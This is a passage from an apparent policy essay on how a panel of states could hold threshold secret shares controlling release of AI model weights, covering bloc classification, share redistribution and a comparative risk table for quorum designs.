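States have accepted being sorted into groups under other treaties, usually by published criteria. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep seabed mining, has a council of 36 members elected in groups. According to the Authority's *Structure and Mandate of the Council*, one group of four comes from states that consumed or imported more than 2% of the world total of certain minerals. The groups vote as chambers, which UNCLOS Debate describes as protecting minority interests while allowing majority rule. The treaty text at ChanRobles Virtual Law Library requires the Authority to list the qualifying states before each election and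 allows only one group to propose a state that qualifies for several groups.

The Green Climate Fund uses broader labels, dividing its board members into those from developed countries and those from developing countries. Third World Network reported that the board agreed in 2019 that a four-fifths majority could pass a decision unless four members from either group voted against it. Designers of a key-custody scheme could define a bloc by defence treaties in force. Governments could check that criterion themselves, and it would be less insulting than a score, but it would miss close partners without a treaty.

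Governments could also manipulate any published score. In the earlier calculation, Britain's corrected voting agreement with the United States in 2021 was 0.56. If the cut-off for sharing a bloc were 0.4, Britain could have fallen below it by reversing eight of its 86 votes. Governments could change their votes on resolutions that matter little to them and keep coordinating on everything else. A required signature makes this more tempting, because a state that passes as unaligned gains extra power for itself and its allies.

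Designers can limit cheating by using votes cast before anyone proposed the panel, and by giving more weight to acts that are hard to fake, such as sanctions. Keeping the formula secret would make cheating harder, but states would have little reason to trust the result. Vetoes do not reliably expose false declarations. In the tests in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, one party gave a false value and no other party vetoed the result, because each was still better off than with no change. Requiring an independent test house to remeasure the disputed cases before a veto could stand resolved the conflicts between parties. An outside body could similarly check the evidence behind a disputed classification.

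### Re-estimating and reissuing shares

A state's bloc classification can become wrong after the shares are issued, so the agreement should set dates for re-estimating it. Annual reviews would be too frequent. If a correlation estimated from one year's votes has a margin of error of about 0.15, the difference between two years has a margin of about 0.21, and many apparent changes of bloc would be noise. Comparing three-year windows reduces that margin to about 0.12. Separate cut-offs would also help, for example 0.5 to join a bloc and 0.3 to leave it, so that a pair near 0.4 does not keep switching.

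Changing the holders does not require anyone to reassemble the key. Desmedt and Jajodia (1997), in *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications*, give the United Nations as an example of an organisation whose growing membership would make an old majority threshold outdated. In their protocol, each member of a group of old holders large enough to use the key splits its share among the new holders, and each new holder combines the pieces it receives into a new share.

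For example, two states hold shares of 77 and 66, which add up to the key, 42, modulo 101. They want to pass control to two other states. The first splits 77 into 30 and 47, and the second splits 66 into 10 and 56. One new holder receives 30 and 10, which add up to 40. The other receives 47 and 56, which add up to 103, or 2 modulo 101. The new shares add up to 42, and nobody has seen the key. Later protocols add checks because a dishonest old holder could hand out invalid pieces in this version.

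The old shares still work until their holders erase them. Under a 6-of-9 rule, at least four holders must erase theirs to leave too few shares to rebuild the key. Six holders who kept copies could still rebuild it despite any later changes, so the panel should also replace the key and encrypt the weights again.

Reissuing shares also needs the consent of six holders, so the four allies could refuse a change that reduced their power. Making shares expire, like the rule updates in Aarne and Petrie's scheme, would prevent a bloc from keeping an outdated allocation indefinitely, but it would also let the bloc threaten a shutdown. Simmons's *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* describes shares that are distributed in advance but are useless until someone sends one more piece of information. Different pieces can activate different secrets, so a panel could prepare shares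 for several rules in peacetime. In Simmons's military examples, a superior commander sends the activating piece. A panel of states has no such superior, so the holders would need to control that piece jointly too.

### Testing a design against several bloc scenarios

Senn and Cachin (2025), in *Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes*, study computer networks whose members disagree about which machines might fail together. Some worry about a shared operating system, others about a shared location or jurisdiction. Their model lets each member choose which attribute to worry about and guarantees that the choices are compatible. It needs one machine for every combination of attribute values, which means at least 16 machines for two attributes with four values each, so it does not fit nine states. The idea of collecting each member's own list of feared groups can still be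 used with nine states.

The first check, before estimating any probabilities, is whether two feared groups together include every holder. If they do, no rule can keep both groups from being able to block or release the model on their own. A rule that stops the first group from blocking must let the remaining holders use the key without it, and those holders all belong to the second group, which could then release the model. The four allies and the old southern voting group of China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia include everyone except Russia. Each group has four members, so a 5-of-9 rule can stop either from blocking or releasing the model alone. If Russia joined the southern group, the two groups would include every holder, and no rule could stop both.

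The full procedure has five steps:

1. Collect several plausible groupings, including those that each prospective holder fears.
2. Check which single blocs could block or release under each design.
3. Calculate both risks for every grouping, with and without a shock to all holders, and with different assumed chances for withholding and for release.
4. Discard any design that another matches or beats on both risks in every grouping.
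5. Choose among the rest according to how much harm each failure would do, and repeat the test at every re-estimation.

The table shows the results of the third step for seven designs, assuming no shocks and a 20% chance per holder. Each cell gives the risk of a block, then the risk of a release. "US with Japan" is the East Asian crisis described earlier, which splits the allies into two pairs. In the last column, Russia acts alone, and the state that replaces Japan joins the southern group.

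| Design | Allies together | US apart | US with Japan | Old voting groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9 | 11.9% / 11.9% | 7.3% / 7.3% | 5.8% / 5.8% | 10.4% / 10.4% |
| 6-of-9 | 21.7% / 5.7% | 16.4% / 2.8% | 14.4% / 1.8% | 36.0% / 4.0% |
| 7-of-9 | 28.3% / 2.1% | 31.2% / 0.7% | 29.5% / 0.5% | 36.0% / 4.0% |
| 6-of-9 with China or Russia | 36.0% / 4.0% | 29.5% / 2.4% | 25.9% / 1.5% | 36.0% / 4.0% |
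| 6-of-9 with India, Brazil or Saudi Arabia | 22.2% / 3.6% | 16.9% / 2.4% | 14.8% / 1.4% | 36.0% / 4.0% |
| 6-of-9, Japan replaced | 16.4% / 2.8% | 12.8% / 1.3% | 12.8% / 1.3% | 23.2% / 7.2% |
| 4-of-5 with joint shares | 26.3% / 0.7% | 26.3% / 0.7% | 32.8% / 0.3% | 23.2% / 7.2% |

Requiring India, Brazil or Saudi Arabia does at least as well as requiring China or Russia on both risks in every column, to the nearest tenth of a point, so the second design is worth choosing only if China and Russia insist on it. Replacing Japan improves on the ordinary 6-of-9 rule in the first three columns, but in the last it nearly doubles the risk of a release because the southern group then holds five shares. A designer who tested only the first column and cared most about preventing a release would choose joint shares, and would face more than ten times the expected risk if the old voting groups returned.
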